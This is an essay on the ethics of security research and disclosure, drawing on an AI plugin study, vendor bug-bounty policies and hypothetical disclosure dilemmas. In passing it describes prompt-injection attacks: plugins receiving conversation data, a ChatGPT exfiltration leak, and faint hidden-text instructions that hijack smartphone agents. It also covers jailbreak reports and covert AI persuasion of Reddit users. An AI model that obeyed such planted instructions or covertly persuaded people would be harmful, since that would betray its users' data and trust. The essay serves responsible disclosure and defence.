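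The worker had no good reason to leave the keys, whereas a researcher usually publishes to protect people. The comparison fits best when a researcher publishes exact instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw even though a general description would have helped defenders just as much. It also assumes that the vandal could not have driven off without those keys. If attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, the researcher contributes less to what they do, so evidence about how soon others would find it affects her responsibility as well as the expected benefits.

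Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, proposes that people are answerable for what another person does if they can reasonably foresee the bad effect and provide the means or the opportunity for it. Her example is a bartender who knows that, however careful she is, she will almost certainly one day serve somebody who then drives drunk. The bartender must take the danger seriously, be able to justify what she does, and try to prevent the harm, but she doesn't have to give up the job. Uniacke thinks the duty not to provide others with the means of doing harm is strong but not absolute.

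Security researchers will often meet both conditions. They can't easily claim that they didn't foresee misuse, since threat modelling consists of foreseeing it. But they can take precautions, such as leaving out details that help attackers much more than defenders. They also have a stronger duty than other people to help if someone misuses their work. A researcher who learns that thieves are using her paper should be quicker to warn users and help with a repair than a colleague who merely read it.

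Intention makes a large difference. *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* (2023) argues that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does if she intentionally creates the conditions that cause it. A researcher who released an attack because she wanted criminals to punish a vendor could not excuse herself by pointing to the criminals' free choice. By contrast, *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* argues that researchers who have been diligent in predicting and reducing misuse are afterwards responsible only for showing "agent regret", the regret people feel about harm they contributed to, even when they were not at fault. That seems reasonable for harm already done, but these researchers may still have to help prevent the next attack.

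Other people are responsible too. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that no single actor can oversee how others will use knowledge, and that sharing responsibility doesn't diminish it. A vendor that ignored a warning is partly to blame for the attacks that follow. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* proposes dividing responsibility between scientists and people better placed to assess the risks without bias.

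### What restraint costs

Researchers who attack no one give up some evidence. OpenAI told the plugin researchers that the issues they had found posed no security risk to its platform. If they had shown a plugin stealing a real user's password, OpenAI might have said the same, but its position would have been harder to defend.

In the invented example, suppose that demonstrating the attack raised the share of flaws that developers repair after private notice from 30% to 50%. The expected harm per flaw would fall from 10.5 to 7.5 units, so refusing to demonstrate the attack would mean accepting 3 extra units of harm per flaw. A consequentialist should count this harm, but it would justify a demonstration on real users only if the demonstration did less than 3 units of harm per flaw and no safer test would persuade developers equally well.

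Often a demonstration isn't needed. Iqbal and colleagues point out that some attacks are obvious once one party has no reason to trust another. For example, a plugin developer who has a user's password could obviously log in to that user's account. In other cases an existing product has already shown the effect in a harmless form. The plugin that made ChatGPT reply in English for a whole session showed that a developer could influence conversations unrelated to his product. OpenAI could still doubt that the model would obey a more damaging instruction, that a malicious plugin would get past its reviewer, or that anyone would install one.

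A researcher can test the first of these doubts without a victim. ChatGPT had a developer mode that let users install plugins from outside the official store. She could write a malicious plugin, install it only on her own account, fill a conversation with invented secrets and see whether the plugin sent them to her own server.

Testing on a local copy is safer still, because it can't overload or corrupt anyone else's system. According to Hantke and colleagues, papers on research ethics in security often recommend controlled tests before experiments on live systems. But a researcher can't download ChatGPT's model, and another model might treat the same instruction differently, so OpenAI could reasonably reply that her result doesn't apply to ChatGPT. For a chatbot, local testing is therefore best for finding mistakes in the test before the researcher repeats it on her own account.

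These tests solve the problem when the question is how the technology behaves and anything they might damage belongs to the researcher or to people who have agreed. They can't show whether a reviewer would approve a malicious plugin or whether strangers would trust it, because that depends on how people behave.

A researcher can sometimes learn what a real developer does with data by creating an email address, giving it to one add-on and nobody else, and waiting to see who writes to it. If advertisements arrive from an unrelated company, she has some evidence that the developer passed the address on or that someone stole it from the developer. This test puts only her own privacy at risk.

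### Honest products as examples of dishonest ones

The plugin researchers used real products to show what an adversary could do. They got this evidence without attacking anyone, but their paper about attackers also included developers who may have done nothing wrong.

Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that the risks they found "may not be deliberate attempts by malicious actors". They add that some may result from the platform, which could make it impossible for a developer to provide better security. This important qualification appears in their description of the method, while the named examples appear later, under headings such as "Credential exfiltration" and "History sniffing". Security specialists use "exfiltrate" for moving data out of a system without permission. The researchers apply the word to a plugin that had to receive conversations to turn them into PDF files. A customer who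 searches for the plugin's name may well find the accusation and miss the qualification.

They are more careful elsewhere. When they report that a playlist plugin broke OpenAI's rule against charging users, they note that it asked for the money openly. They also date their analyses and link to recordings of their conversations with many of the plugins. A developer can use a recording to dispute a finding, or the date to show that he has since fixed the problem.

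Researchers have good reasons to name products, since doing so lets readers check the evidence and lets users decide whether to stop using an add-on. These reasons are strongest when the finding is about the product itself, for example that it falsely claims to encrypt users' data. They are weaker when the product only illustrates a weakness in the platform. The two plugins for managing remote computers mainly served that purpose, and the researchers could have made the same point with a plugin of their own.

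Leaving out a plugin's name only partly solves the problem. Few plugins managed remote computers, so a curious reader could probably have identified one from its description, and without the name its users would have found it harder to learn about the risk. Careful wording is more useful. The researchers could have written that a plugin "receives" passwords, and in the same paragraph explained why it needs them and said that they had no evidence of misuse. An honest developer might still dislike appearing in the paper, but would have little reason to complain of being portrayed as a thief.

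### Studies that acted on people without asking

Two well-known studies show what can go wrong when researchers experiment on other people. One is the "hypocrite commits" study mentioned earlier, in which University of Minnesota researchers submitted vulnerable code to open-source projects. They experimented on the people who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, report that the researchers contacted their ethics board only after being advised to during peer review, and that the board decided the work was not research on human subjects.

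The maintainers, like the developer who adds a calendar feature for a fake customer, gave their time without knowing they were part of an experiment. So they had grounds for complaint even if no flawed code ever reached a user.

In the other study, which became public in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a debating forum on Reddit to see whether the comments could change people's minds. They did this without telling the people they argued with. Sri Ramulu and colleagues mention this lack of consent alongside another study, in which researchers sent companies deceptive legal requests to see how they would respond.

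The Zurich researchers didn't break into any computer, so if "we attacked no one" means only that, it would excuse their experiment as easily as the plugin study. The more important difference is that the plugin researchers mostly examined software from their own accounts, while the Zurich researchers tested how unsuspecting people behaved. Publishing the risky plugin, which Iqbal and colleagues decided against, would have had the same fault as the Zurich experiment, because it would have tested OpenAI's reviewer and perhaps strangers who installed the plugin.

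Researchers can ask for consent to such experiments without revealing the date or the details. Maintainers could agree to receive a few test submissions at some point during the next year, and members of a forum could agree that they may sometimes be debating an AI system. Defenders of experiments without consent can object that a maintainer who expects flawed code will look harder for it, but with so little warning the results would be only a little less realistic. People who volunteer may also differ from people who don't. Both are real losses for the researchers, but they are a poor reason to take the choice away from everyone else. If nobody would volunteer even on those terms, the researchers would learn that people object to the experiment before running it on anyone.

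## Who must be told before publication, and why?

Iqbal and colleagues attacked no one, but they still told OpenAI and the plugin developers what they had found. The usual advice to "notify them first" combines three possible rights that take different amounts of time to meet. A person may have a right to know about a finding before the public does, which requires only an email. She may have a right to respond, and it could take a few weeks for the researchers to hear from her and correct a mistake or print her side. Or she may have a right to time for a repair, which could take months.

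### Four reasons to give notice

The most familiar reason to tell the developer before publication is to protect users. Suppose a researcher finds that the flat-finding app receives its users' whole conversations, and the developer could stop this within a month. If the researcher waits that month, attackers who read her paper will find nothing to exploit. This is the best argument for giving developers a right to time for repairs. But the time is for the users' benefit, so the developer can't use it as she likes. If the developer makes clear that she will do nothing, waiting longer only postpones the danger and leaves users unwarned.

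Researchers also owe fairness to the people they criticise. A restaurant critic who is about to report rats in the kitchen should call the chef first, because the claim could ruin the restaurant and the chef may be able to show that it is wrong. The critic doesn't need to call before describing the soup as bland, since readers can taste it and disagree. A statement that an app "takes" conversations is more like the report of rats, so fairness supports a right to respond. It doesn't support a veto, which the owner of one file-sharing service demanded in *Security Analysis of Chain-FS service* (2025).

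Respect for persons supports a right to know. A lone developer whose app is the main example in a paper shouldn't have to hear about it from an angry customer. It is less clear that respect requires the researcher to tell her before everyone else if knowing sooner wouldn't change what she does. Users are persons too, and the conversations they have with the app are theirs, so respect alone can't explain why the developer should hear first. The reason must be that telling everyone at once would endanger users.

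Finally, people have come to expect notice before publication. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), researchers commonly give a vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish details. Vendors follow a similar custom when they find flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports them. A researcher who submits a report under a vendor's rules has also agreed to those rules, and so has a duty to follow them, much like the duty to keep a promise.

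But an expectation creates a duty only if the practice behind it is defensible. Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 prohibit researchers from publishing details of a flaw before a fix is available, so a vendor there may expect silence for as long as it leaves the flaw unrepaired. The law gives researchers a reason to keep quiet without giving the vendor a moral claim to their silence. The 90-day custom also gives vendors reason to expect publication, so a vendor that knows the date can't claim surprise when the paper appears.

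When there is nothing to fix, fairness is just as strong a reason to notify the developer before publication, because an accusation can be just as damaging and just as mistaken. Protecting users no longer justifies a wait, unless someone could use the time to help them in another way. Respect is still a reason to tell people, but not to tell them early. Custom is little guide here because it developed for flaws that vendors could repair. The researcher therefore owes the developer a chance to reply, and a few weeks should be enough.

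It is easy to overlook protections against misuse when there is no bug to fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature. Google still wants protections against large-scale misuse of such features. Similarly, the developers of the plugins for managing remote computers had no bug to remove, but OpenAI could still have made the platform safer.

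### What each recipient can claim

A vendor that can repair a flaw has all three claims while it is working on the repair. If it answers that there is no security risk, as OpenAI told the plugin researchers, it has had its chance to respond and has given up most of its claim to more time. Researchers should make sure that the vendor understood the report before they act on that answer.

Developers who can't repair a flaw don't need months of delay, but they do need some notice so they can respond before the public reads about it, though days may be enough. For example, the developer of the travel plugin couldn't stop ChatGPT from sending it a user's health problems, but he could delete the data on arrival, withdraw the plugin, warn his users or press OpenAI for a change. Fairness is another reason to tell him, because readers will see his product named in connection with someone else's fault.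 The paper should also say whose fault it is.

If a paper uses a product only as an illustration, the product's developer has a right to respond and little else. The researcher can send her the passage about her product rather than the whole paper, which keeps the other findings private. *Health Advertising on Facebook* (2022) lists the dates on which its researchers, advised by CERT/CC, contacted companies they had used as examples. They wrote to Ciitizen and Invitae on 10 December 2021 and to Color Genomics three days later. Only Ciitizen and Invitae answered, and not until January, so a two-week limit would have missed both replies. A month would have been fairer, at least over a holiday. If the developer hasn't replied by then, the researcher can publish without her response.

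Users have the strongest claim to know, since the passwords and conversations are theirs, but they are the hardest to tell privately. A researcher usually doesn't know who they are, and if she tells all of them, attackers will find out too. She can, however, warn users without explaining the flaw. "Disconnect this app until its developer has fixed a privacy problem" is all a user needs, and an attacker learns from it only where to look. If users can protect themselves that easily, an early warning is probably worth the risk when the repair will take months, but probably not when it will take three days. If users can do nothing because the data has already leaked from a server they don't control, an early warning worries them without helping them, and it gives attackers a hint.

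The vendor is often best placed to send such a warning, because users connect their apps through its product and it can limit the message to the people affected. A researcher can ask for this in her first report.

Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, call software maintainers "direct" stakeholders and the software's users "indirect" ones, because research affects users only through a longer chain of events. The distinction helps researchers remember whom to list, but reading it as a ranking would be a mistake, since the people furthest from the study may have the most to lose.

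### When to send the notices

In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX expects researchers to disclose a vulnerability to the responsible parties as soon as they discover it, "absent strong and convincing reasons otherwise". Attackers may find the flaw on their own and a fix takes time, so waiting to disclose it leaves users exposed for longer. Researchers who want to wait must argue that the delay is best for users or for people in general. Reviewers may reject a paper if the researchers neither disclosed the flaw before submitting nor made that argument.

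This rule is harder to apply to a survey of many products than to a single flaw. Iqbal and colleagues analysed the two plugins for managing remote computers on 7 June 2023 and tested the travel plugin on 31 July. If they waited to report all their findings together, they held back the first one for at least 54 days.

Researchers might wait to report their findings together because a vendor that fixes the first flaw changes the product they are still measuring. USENIX would not accept this reason, since it is unrelated to users' interests, and a team can avoid most of the problem by keeping dated copies of its evidence. A better reason for delay is that an early report may be wrong and waste the recipient's time, which would justify a few days of checking.

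The order of the notices also matters, because anyone who receives a report may leak it. If a researcher sends her full findings to 40 developers, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. She can reduce this risk by giving the full report only to the vendor and telling each developer only about his own app. If a developer can make a fix, she should tell him when she tells the vendor, because a delay wouldn't help his users. If he can't, she may tell him later, as long as he still has time to reply before publication.

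### Whose flaw is it?

In ordinary software, whoever wrote the faulty code can usually correct it, but responsibility for a chatbot's flaws is harder to assign. With the travel plugin, the model sent details of the user's health problems, the platform allowed it, and the plugin's server accepted the data. OpenAI could have trained the model to send less or made the platform ask the user first. The developer could have made his server reject what it didn't need, though by then the data would already have left the conversation. Each party could reasonably think the problem was someone else's to fix. A researcher who reports to only one of them may get an accurate reply but no fix, so she should send them all the same description and tell each who else has it.

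A vendor may also classify a finding as model behaviour rather than a security flaw. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes a leak that used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The researcher reported the leak to OpenAI, which ruled the report not applicable. MITRE, which issues CVE numbers to identify publicly known flaws, replied that it couldn't issue one for a web application that customers don't control. IPA, a Japanese agency, thought OpenAI's terms of use prevented it from acting. The researcher then published as soon as possible, arguing that the leak was severe and that OpenAI could easily stop it by temporarily blocking ChatGPT from opening web addresses supplied by users.

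That decision seems defensible. OpenAI had already had a chance to respond, and its answer suggested that it would not fix the leak. Publication risked telling attackers about a leak that still worked, but the risk was easier to justify because OpenAI could close the leak quickly if publicity persuaded it to. As *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* explains, a researcher whom a vendor ignores can often get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's cooperation. MITRE's reply suggests that this may not work for a chatbot that runs on its vendor's own servers.

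*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a process for reporting flaws that go beyond security vulnerabilities, so a researcher would not have to establish that a flaw counts as a vulnerability before anyone read her report. The paper also notes that vendors occasionally reject a report without discussion and then quietly address the problem. A researcher whose report is rejected should therefore test the product again before she says publicly that the flaw remains.

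Several vendors may share the same weakness, since language models tend to fail in similar ways. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviewed earlier cases involving several vendors and found that the list of recipients tends to grow. The finders of a 2017 flaw in Wi-Fi security first notified at least six vendors and eventually notified 84. For Trojan Source, a flaw made public in 2021 that affected much of the software industry, the number grew from 13 to 19. In a third case involving eight or more vendors, five released fixes, two did not, and one stopped supporting its product.

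If the researchers in the third case had waited for every vendor, they would never have published. But if each vendor chooses its own date, the first one to announce a fix exposes the customers of all the others. A common deadline is the most practical compromise, and USENIX suggests asking a coordinator, such as the US government agency CISA, to help. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, proposed in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that AI developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. If they did so reliably, a researcher could report a shared weakness once, instead of having to find the right contact at every company as she does now.

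### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcome reports of technical flaws but exclude much of what their models say and do from their security programmes. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* both make this distinction. Google made a similar one in 2025 when it announced bounties (payments for useful reports) for AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

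| Vendor | What its security or AI reward programme leaves out | Where else a researcher can turn | What it asks before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks, invented content, policy bypasses | Separate safety channels, including a safety bounty opened in March 2026 | Under its 2024 bounty rules, wait for authorisation, which it aimed to give within 90 days |
| Anthropic | Adversarial testing of its models, problems with prompts and responses | A separate email address, and a bounty for jailbreaks that work on almost any request | Wait for written notice, though it says it wants only to coordinate timing |
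| Google | Prompt injections, jailbreaks, alignment issues | It invites reports outside the programme | Reasonable notice and time to fix, as a condition of a reward |

The second channels are an improvement on 2023, when the plugin researchers learned of the other forum only from OpenAI's reply. When OpenAI (2026) announced its safety bounty, it promised that its two teams would pass reports to each other where necessary. The bounty also covers cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent (a model that acts on her behalf) or causes her sensitive information to leak. The leak that OpenAI ruled not applicable in 2024 looks like such a case.

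To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to pay for, because a model's responses vary and reviewers need to confirm the report, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 20% of the time has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of working at least once in five independent attempts on the same person. A researcher whose finding misses the threshold should still report it.

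Third-party add-ons are a weak point in these policies. Anthropic doesn't cover systems that other companies run, even those on its own web domain, and tells researchers to follow those companies' procedures. OpenAI requires anyone testing connections through the Model Context Protocol to follow the third party's terms of service. Both positions are reasonable, since neither company can authorize tests of someone else's server, but a lone developer may have no procedure for researchers to follow. Anthropic asks researchers who find a weakness that affects several AI services to send a separate report to each.

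Anthropic's statements on publication are hard to reconcile. Researchers must agree not to reveal a flaw until they receive written notice from the company, yet Anthropic also says that it fully supports their right to publish. Taken literally, the requirement would give Anthropic a veto if the notice never came. Treating the statement of support as the company's real position is more charitable and probably more accurate. OpenAI's 2024 rules raised the same problem, because a company can miss its target date for giving permission. Google's position is clearer. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* ties time for repair to the reward and adds that "we buy bugs, not silence". Google also comments on draft papers if researchers share them, which lets it respond without controlling the result.

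### Two decisions from 2026

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied five open-source agents that use screenshots to operate a smartphone. They designed seven attacks, including one that hides instructions in text too faint for a person to notice, and each agent was vulnerable to at least six of them. They first contacted companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, but these open-source projects didn't clearly fall within what a vendor's security team usually handles. The projects had no private channel for reporting flaws, so the researchers sent detailed reports through public project contacts and outside reporting services, and allowed 90 days "where feasible".

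The researchers looked for the right people and kept looking when the first ones couldn't help. They don't say for how many projects 90 days was feasible, or whether the public contacts included pages that anyone could read, and readers need both facts to judge the result. Posting a detailed report on such a page would have been a form of publication. A safer first step would be to post a request for a private address without describing the flaw. The researchers also warn that some flaws may stay unfixed because maintainers don't respond or have abandoned their projects. Their decision to withhold ready-to-use attack code is especially valuable for the users of those projects.

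*ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author did not notify the companies before publication because, in the author's view, the techniques were already public and revealed no new technical vulnerability.

This reasoning answers the argument that vendors need time for repairs fairly well. A vendor doesn't need 90 days to learn of a technique it has known about for years, and attackers gain little from reading about it again. But a vendor may know that a technique exists without knowing that it still works on a particular product. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos distinguish "disclosure", in which a researcher tells a vendor about a new flaw, from "notification", in which she tells people that their own systems still have a known one. A hospital manager may have read about a flaw years ago without realising that one of his servers has it.

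So when a weakness is already public, researchers have little reason to delay publication for long, but they still have a reason to notify the vendors. A paper that names three companies' products as faulty should also give those companies a chance to respond. Notifying them would have taken three emails, and Anthropic, for one, has an address for reports of this kind. The vendors probably knew about this sort of jailbreak already, so failing to notify them may have done little harm. But skipping notice whenever a weakness is considered public would be a bad general rule, because many dangerous flaws are new examples of a known type, and a researcher could describe almost any of them as already public.

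### Do notices lead to repairs?

A researcher who finds a weakness in hundreds of add-ons has to write to hundreds of developers. The closest evidence on notifying so many people comes from trials in which researchers told website and network operators about known flaws.

| Trial | Whom the researchers contacted | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed study, 2014 | Network operators, with 4,648 emails about 212,805 machines | 57% |
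| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Network operators with exposed industrial controls, machines that attackers could use to flood others with traffic, or faulty firewalls; 9,918 emails | Up to 18% |
| *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, 2021 | Website operators, by letter or email, with or without a description of possible attacks | 45.3% with the description, 52.0% without it, 4.3% with no notice |

The first two rows come from Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's review. The 57% figure probably overstates the emails' effect, because Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, was in the news and many operators would have repaired it anyway. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) gives better evidence because it included a control group that wasn't notified, and very few of those operators repaired anything. Letters worked better than emails. Describing possible attacks lowered the overall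 repair rate, but most of the drop came from one type of flaw. For the other types, the descriptions raised the rate by between 6.3 and 10.7 percentage points, though the samples were small. Researchers therefore can't assume that frightening developers will make them act.

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) reports mixed results for other ways of improving a notice. In several trials, more comprehensive messages led to more repairs. Li and colleagues found that repeating a notice had no effect, but Stock and colleagues found a small effect in their own 2016 trial. In another experiment, they collected addresses by hand and tried post, telephone and social media. These sometimes worked better than ordinary email, but 364 messages divided among ten groups are too few to show which is best. Trust in the sender may matter too. If so, a notice from OpenAI about an app on its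 own platform would probably have more effect than one from a stranger at a university.

Some recipients want to act but don't know how. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes notices telling website publishers that other sites could earn advertising money through their accounts. One publisher replied to ask what to do. Another recipient complained that the email was "frustratingly alarmist and devoid of actionable information", but came to appreciate the research after several more messages. A notice should therefore suggest a remedy, and the researcher should set aside time to answer questions.

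These trials also suggest that a developer's silence is poor evidence of refusal. In the invented example from the discussion of benefits and harms, developers repaired 30% of the flaws after private notice, a rate between the results of Li and colleagues and those of the letter trial. Many of the developers who made no repairs may never have seen the message. A researcher should try a second channel before writing that a developer ignored her.

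Large mailings can themselves cause harm, for example if a spreadsheet error sends one developer the details of a competitor's flaw. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) recommends automating data handling, which its researchers found improved accuracy and saved work. Control groups are also a problem, because the researchers know that these operators are at risk and choose not to tell them yet. Delaying notice is easier to justify when the flaw is already public, but only if the wait is short and the control group receives the same notice afterwards. For a new flaw, the delay would conflict with the USENIX rule, because a cleaner experiment doesn't protect the people in the control group.

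### When the inbox is full

Somebody has to stop work to check the claim in each notice. In their 2025 review, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos cited earlier evidence that the number of reports had become a burden for people running disclosure programmes. By 2026, AI tools had made it possible to write reports with very little effort. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source reward programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributed this to a surge of invalid reports written with AI. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quoted Google as saying the vast majority of the automated submissions were not valid.

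Google can pay people to read reports, but many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced the end of their own bug bounty in late January 2026. Linux maintainers called themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. A maintainer who spends 20 minutes on each of 150 worthless reports loses 50 hours she could have spent repairing real flaws.

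She can't ignore reports from AI tools, because many of the flaws they find are real. TechRadar reported that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, after it had begun using AI to look for them. She also can't rely on the fixes that AI tools suggest. In a test by the security company 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written fixes left at least one existing route of attack open.

All this makes the duty to notify more demanding. A researcher should reproduce a flaw herself before she reports it, and combine findings that have the same cause unless the recipient wants them separately, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which covers the company's own discoveries, is a good model for anyone who reports in bulk. It commits the company to having people review its reports, suggesting fixes where it can, and adjusting the pace of its submissions to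 what maintainers can manage. Pacing delays reports that USENIX would want a researcher to make at once, so she should send the most dangerous findings first and hold back the minor ones.

Sometimes a careful researcher can't deliver her report. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple limited how many reports each researcher could submit, with a 30-day wait between batches. This limit stopped the Italian company Bynario from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple has since contacted the company.

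Users are still owed protection when a vendor stops accepting reports, so a finder in Bynario's position shouldn't publish the details the next day. She could ask for a higher limit, which Apple allows, or take the flaw to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. If nobody answers, she could announce that the flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. She should also keep a record of each attempt to report the flaw, because the vendor may later say she never tried.

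## What if benefits and duties point in different directions?

Telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it usually protects users and treats the vendor fairly, so consequentialists and deontologists can both recommend it. Kohno and colleagues looked for cases where the two would disagree. They wrote dozens of scenarios based on their experience as researchers and conference reviewers, and set aside those in which the theories agreed or gave no clear answer. They developed three scenarios, involving a medical implant that nobody can repair, stolen job applications, and a reviewer who learns of a flaw in her employer's product. Because they designed these scenarios to produce disagreement, the scenarios show how a conflict can arise but not how often researchers face one.

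### The implant nobody can repair

In scenario A, the implant adds an average of ten years to a patient's life. About 85,000 people in the United States have one, and doctors are still implanting the bankrupt manufacturer's leftover stock. Kohno and colleagues stipulate that no attack will occur, that publishing the flaw would teach the field nothing, and that most patients would prefer not to know about it. The researchers must tell everyone or no one, because word would leak from any group large enough to include the doctors concerned.

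Consequentialism implies that the researchers should keep quiet. If 1% of the American patients had their implants removed because of the news, and each lost the full ten years, they would lose 8,500 years of life in total to avoid an attack that was never going to happen. Other patients would keep their implants and worry. Deontology implies that the researchers must disclose the flaw, because patients have a right to informed consent. Opinions were split when Kohno and colleagues ran an informal poll on a similar version of the case.

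The assumption that nobody will attack creates the conflict, but it also weakens the duty. Surgeons don't usually warn patients about things that cannot happen, so informed consent may not cover a flaw nobody will exploit. A deontologist can answer that patients, not researchers, should decide which facts matter to them. That answer is strongest for people who haven't yet had the operation, since they can still refuse it.

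Suppose instead that publication might attract attackers. The consequentialist has another reason for silence, unless attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway and patients could use the warning to protect themselves. The deontologist has conflicting duties, because telling patients the truth would also put them in danger. Kohno and colleagues acknowledge that a deontologist would have to consider the rights of any patients whom publication endangered.

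The conflict is smaller if the researchers have other options. They could hand the decision to the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, or work with doctors on a message that causes less alarm. If careful wording cut removals from 1% to 0.1%, the loss would fall to 850 years of life, though a strict consequentialist would still object to losing any. Manufacturers could prevent the dilemma by depositing their code with someone who can repair the device if they go out of business.

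### The stolen applications and the confidential paper

A consequentialist should study the stolen applications in scenario B. Thieves have already violated the applicants' privacy, and analysts expect the company to handle a hundred times as many applicants a month in five years. Far more people could therefore benefit from a fairer system than suffered from the theft. Attackers will study the data too, and the researchers could propose defences. Under the Kantian analysis described earlier, the study would be wrong because it would use past applicants merely as a means.

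The consequentialist argument for the study is incomplete. The researchers create a risk of a second leak because they have to keep a copy of the data in case the company disputes their results. Kohno and colleagues also stipulate that anyone the corrected system no longer recommends will still find a job they want. In real life, correcting a biased system may mostly change who gets a job, so one applicant's gain is often another's loss. Without the stipulation, the total benefit could be small, and the best reason for the study would be a deontological one, that applicants have a right to fair treatment. The dispute would then be between past applicants' right to privacy and future applicants' right to fairness.

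The researchers could also avoid the stolen data by sending the company pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or gender, and comparing the results. This would waste some employers' time, might break the company's terms, and would reveal less about past decisions. But if it answered the main question, a consequentialist should probably prefer it too, because it would bring most of the benefit without ignoring the applicants who asked everyone to delete their data.

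In scenario C, the researchers plan to tell the reviewer's employer about the flaw only after the conference accepts their confidential paper, and they don't say why. A consequentialist reviewer who looks only at this case will tell her employer at once. The researchers would lose some control over the timing and perhaps some credit, while millions of users could suffer serious harm if nobody starts on a repair. But a rule consequentialist would consider that some researchers would stop submitting papers about unrepaired flaws if reviewers broke confidentiality whenever they thought the stakes were high enough. She might therefore agree with the Kantian that the reviewer must keep her promise, in which case the conflict comes from judging single acts, not from consequentialism itself.

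A real reviewer could go to the conference's chairs, who could ask the authors when they plan to notify the company. Kohno and colleagues see two difficulties with this. The authors may agree to notify early only because they fear for their paper, and the company would get an early warning just because one of its employees sits on the committee. Requiring authors to notify companies before submitting avoids both problems, but it is hard on authors who expect the company to sue.

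### Seven versions of one disclosure

Kohno and colleagues explore that difficulty in seven more scenarios, D1 to D7, changing a few facts at a time. In the first six, researchers have found a flaw that would let attackers steal a quarter of a user's retirement savings. The company has ten million users, who can't move their money elsewhere, and attacks would hit 15% of users each month while the flaw stays open. A repair takes six months once the company starts work. Attackers need three months to turn a published flaw into an attack, and if nobody publishes, they will find the flaw themselves and be ready in a year.

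| Scenario | What is different | Months of attacks if the researchers notify first | Months of attacks if they publish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The company repairs flaws promptly and doesn't sue | 0 | 3 |
| D2 | It sues, and ignores flaws until attackers strike or the public complains | 6 | 3 |
| D3 | Its industry behaves as in D2, but nobody knows whether it does | 0 or 6 | 3 |
| D4 | As D3, and attackers may never find the flaw themselves | 0 or 6 | 3 |
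| D5 | It sues, but repairs flaws promptly | 0 | 3 |
| D6 | As D5, and a lawsuit would stop a student from graduating | 0 | 3 |
| D7 | As D1, but its users share sexual images of people without their consent | 0 | 3 |

If attackers never rob the same person twice, they rob 4.5 million people in three months and 9 million in six. In D1, notifying first protects everyone, and Kohno and colleagues consider the answer obvious. They leave the other six cases open for discussion.

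In D2, a private report starts a legal battle that prevents publication for at least three years. The company does nothing until attacks begin after a year, and users then wait six months for a repair. Giving notice doubles the number of victims, adding 4.5 million, so a consequentialist should publish without it. A deontologist can agree if she thinks researchers owe notice mainly for the users' sake, because notice would harm users here. But anyone who thinks the people who run a company have an absolute right to be told first would have to accept the extra victims. Iqbal and colleagues asserted that OpenAI had a right to be told first, but did not say whether it could be outweighed.

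D3 is more realistic, because researchers often know an industry's reputation better than a particular company's. Let *x* be the chance that the company is as bad as the rest. On average, notice then leads to 6*x* months of attacks and publication leads to 3, so notice is better if *x* is below 50%. A deontologist may object that it is unfair to judge a company by the rest of its industry. That is a good reason to investigate further, for example by asking, before revealing anything about the flaw, how the company handles reports. It is a weaker reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt, because users would be harmed if the company turned out to be as bad as the rest.

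In D4, attackers may never find the flaw unless the researchers publish it. If *y* is the chance that attackers find it on their own, and a bad company would succeed in keeping it secret, notice leads to 6*xy* months of attacks on average. With *x* at 80% and *y* at 50%, that is 2.4 months, compared with 3 months after publication. So notice can be the safer choice even when the company is probably bad, because publication makes attacks certain.

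In D5, researchers have analysed a company like the one in D2 and decided to publish without notice. The day before publication, they learn that the company now repairs flaws promptly, although it still sues. If they gave notice, they would have to give up publishing for at least three years, but publishing now would harm 4.5 million people. They are tenured professors who don't need the paper. Both theories favour notice, so the conflict is between what is right and what suits the researchers.

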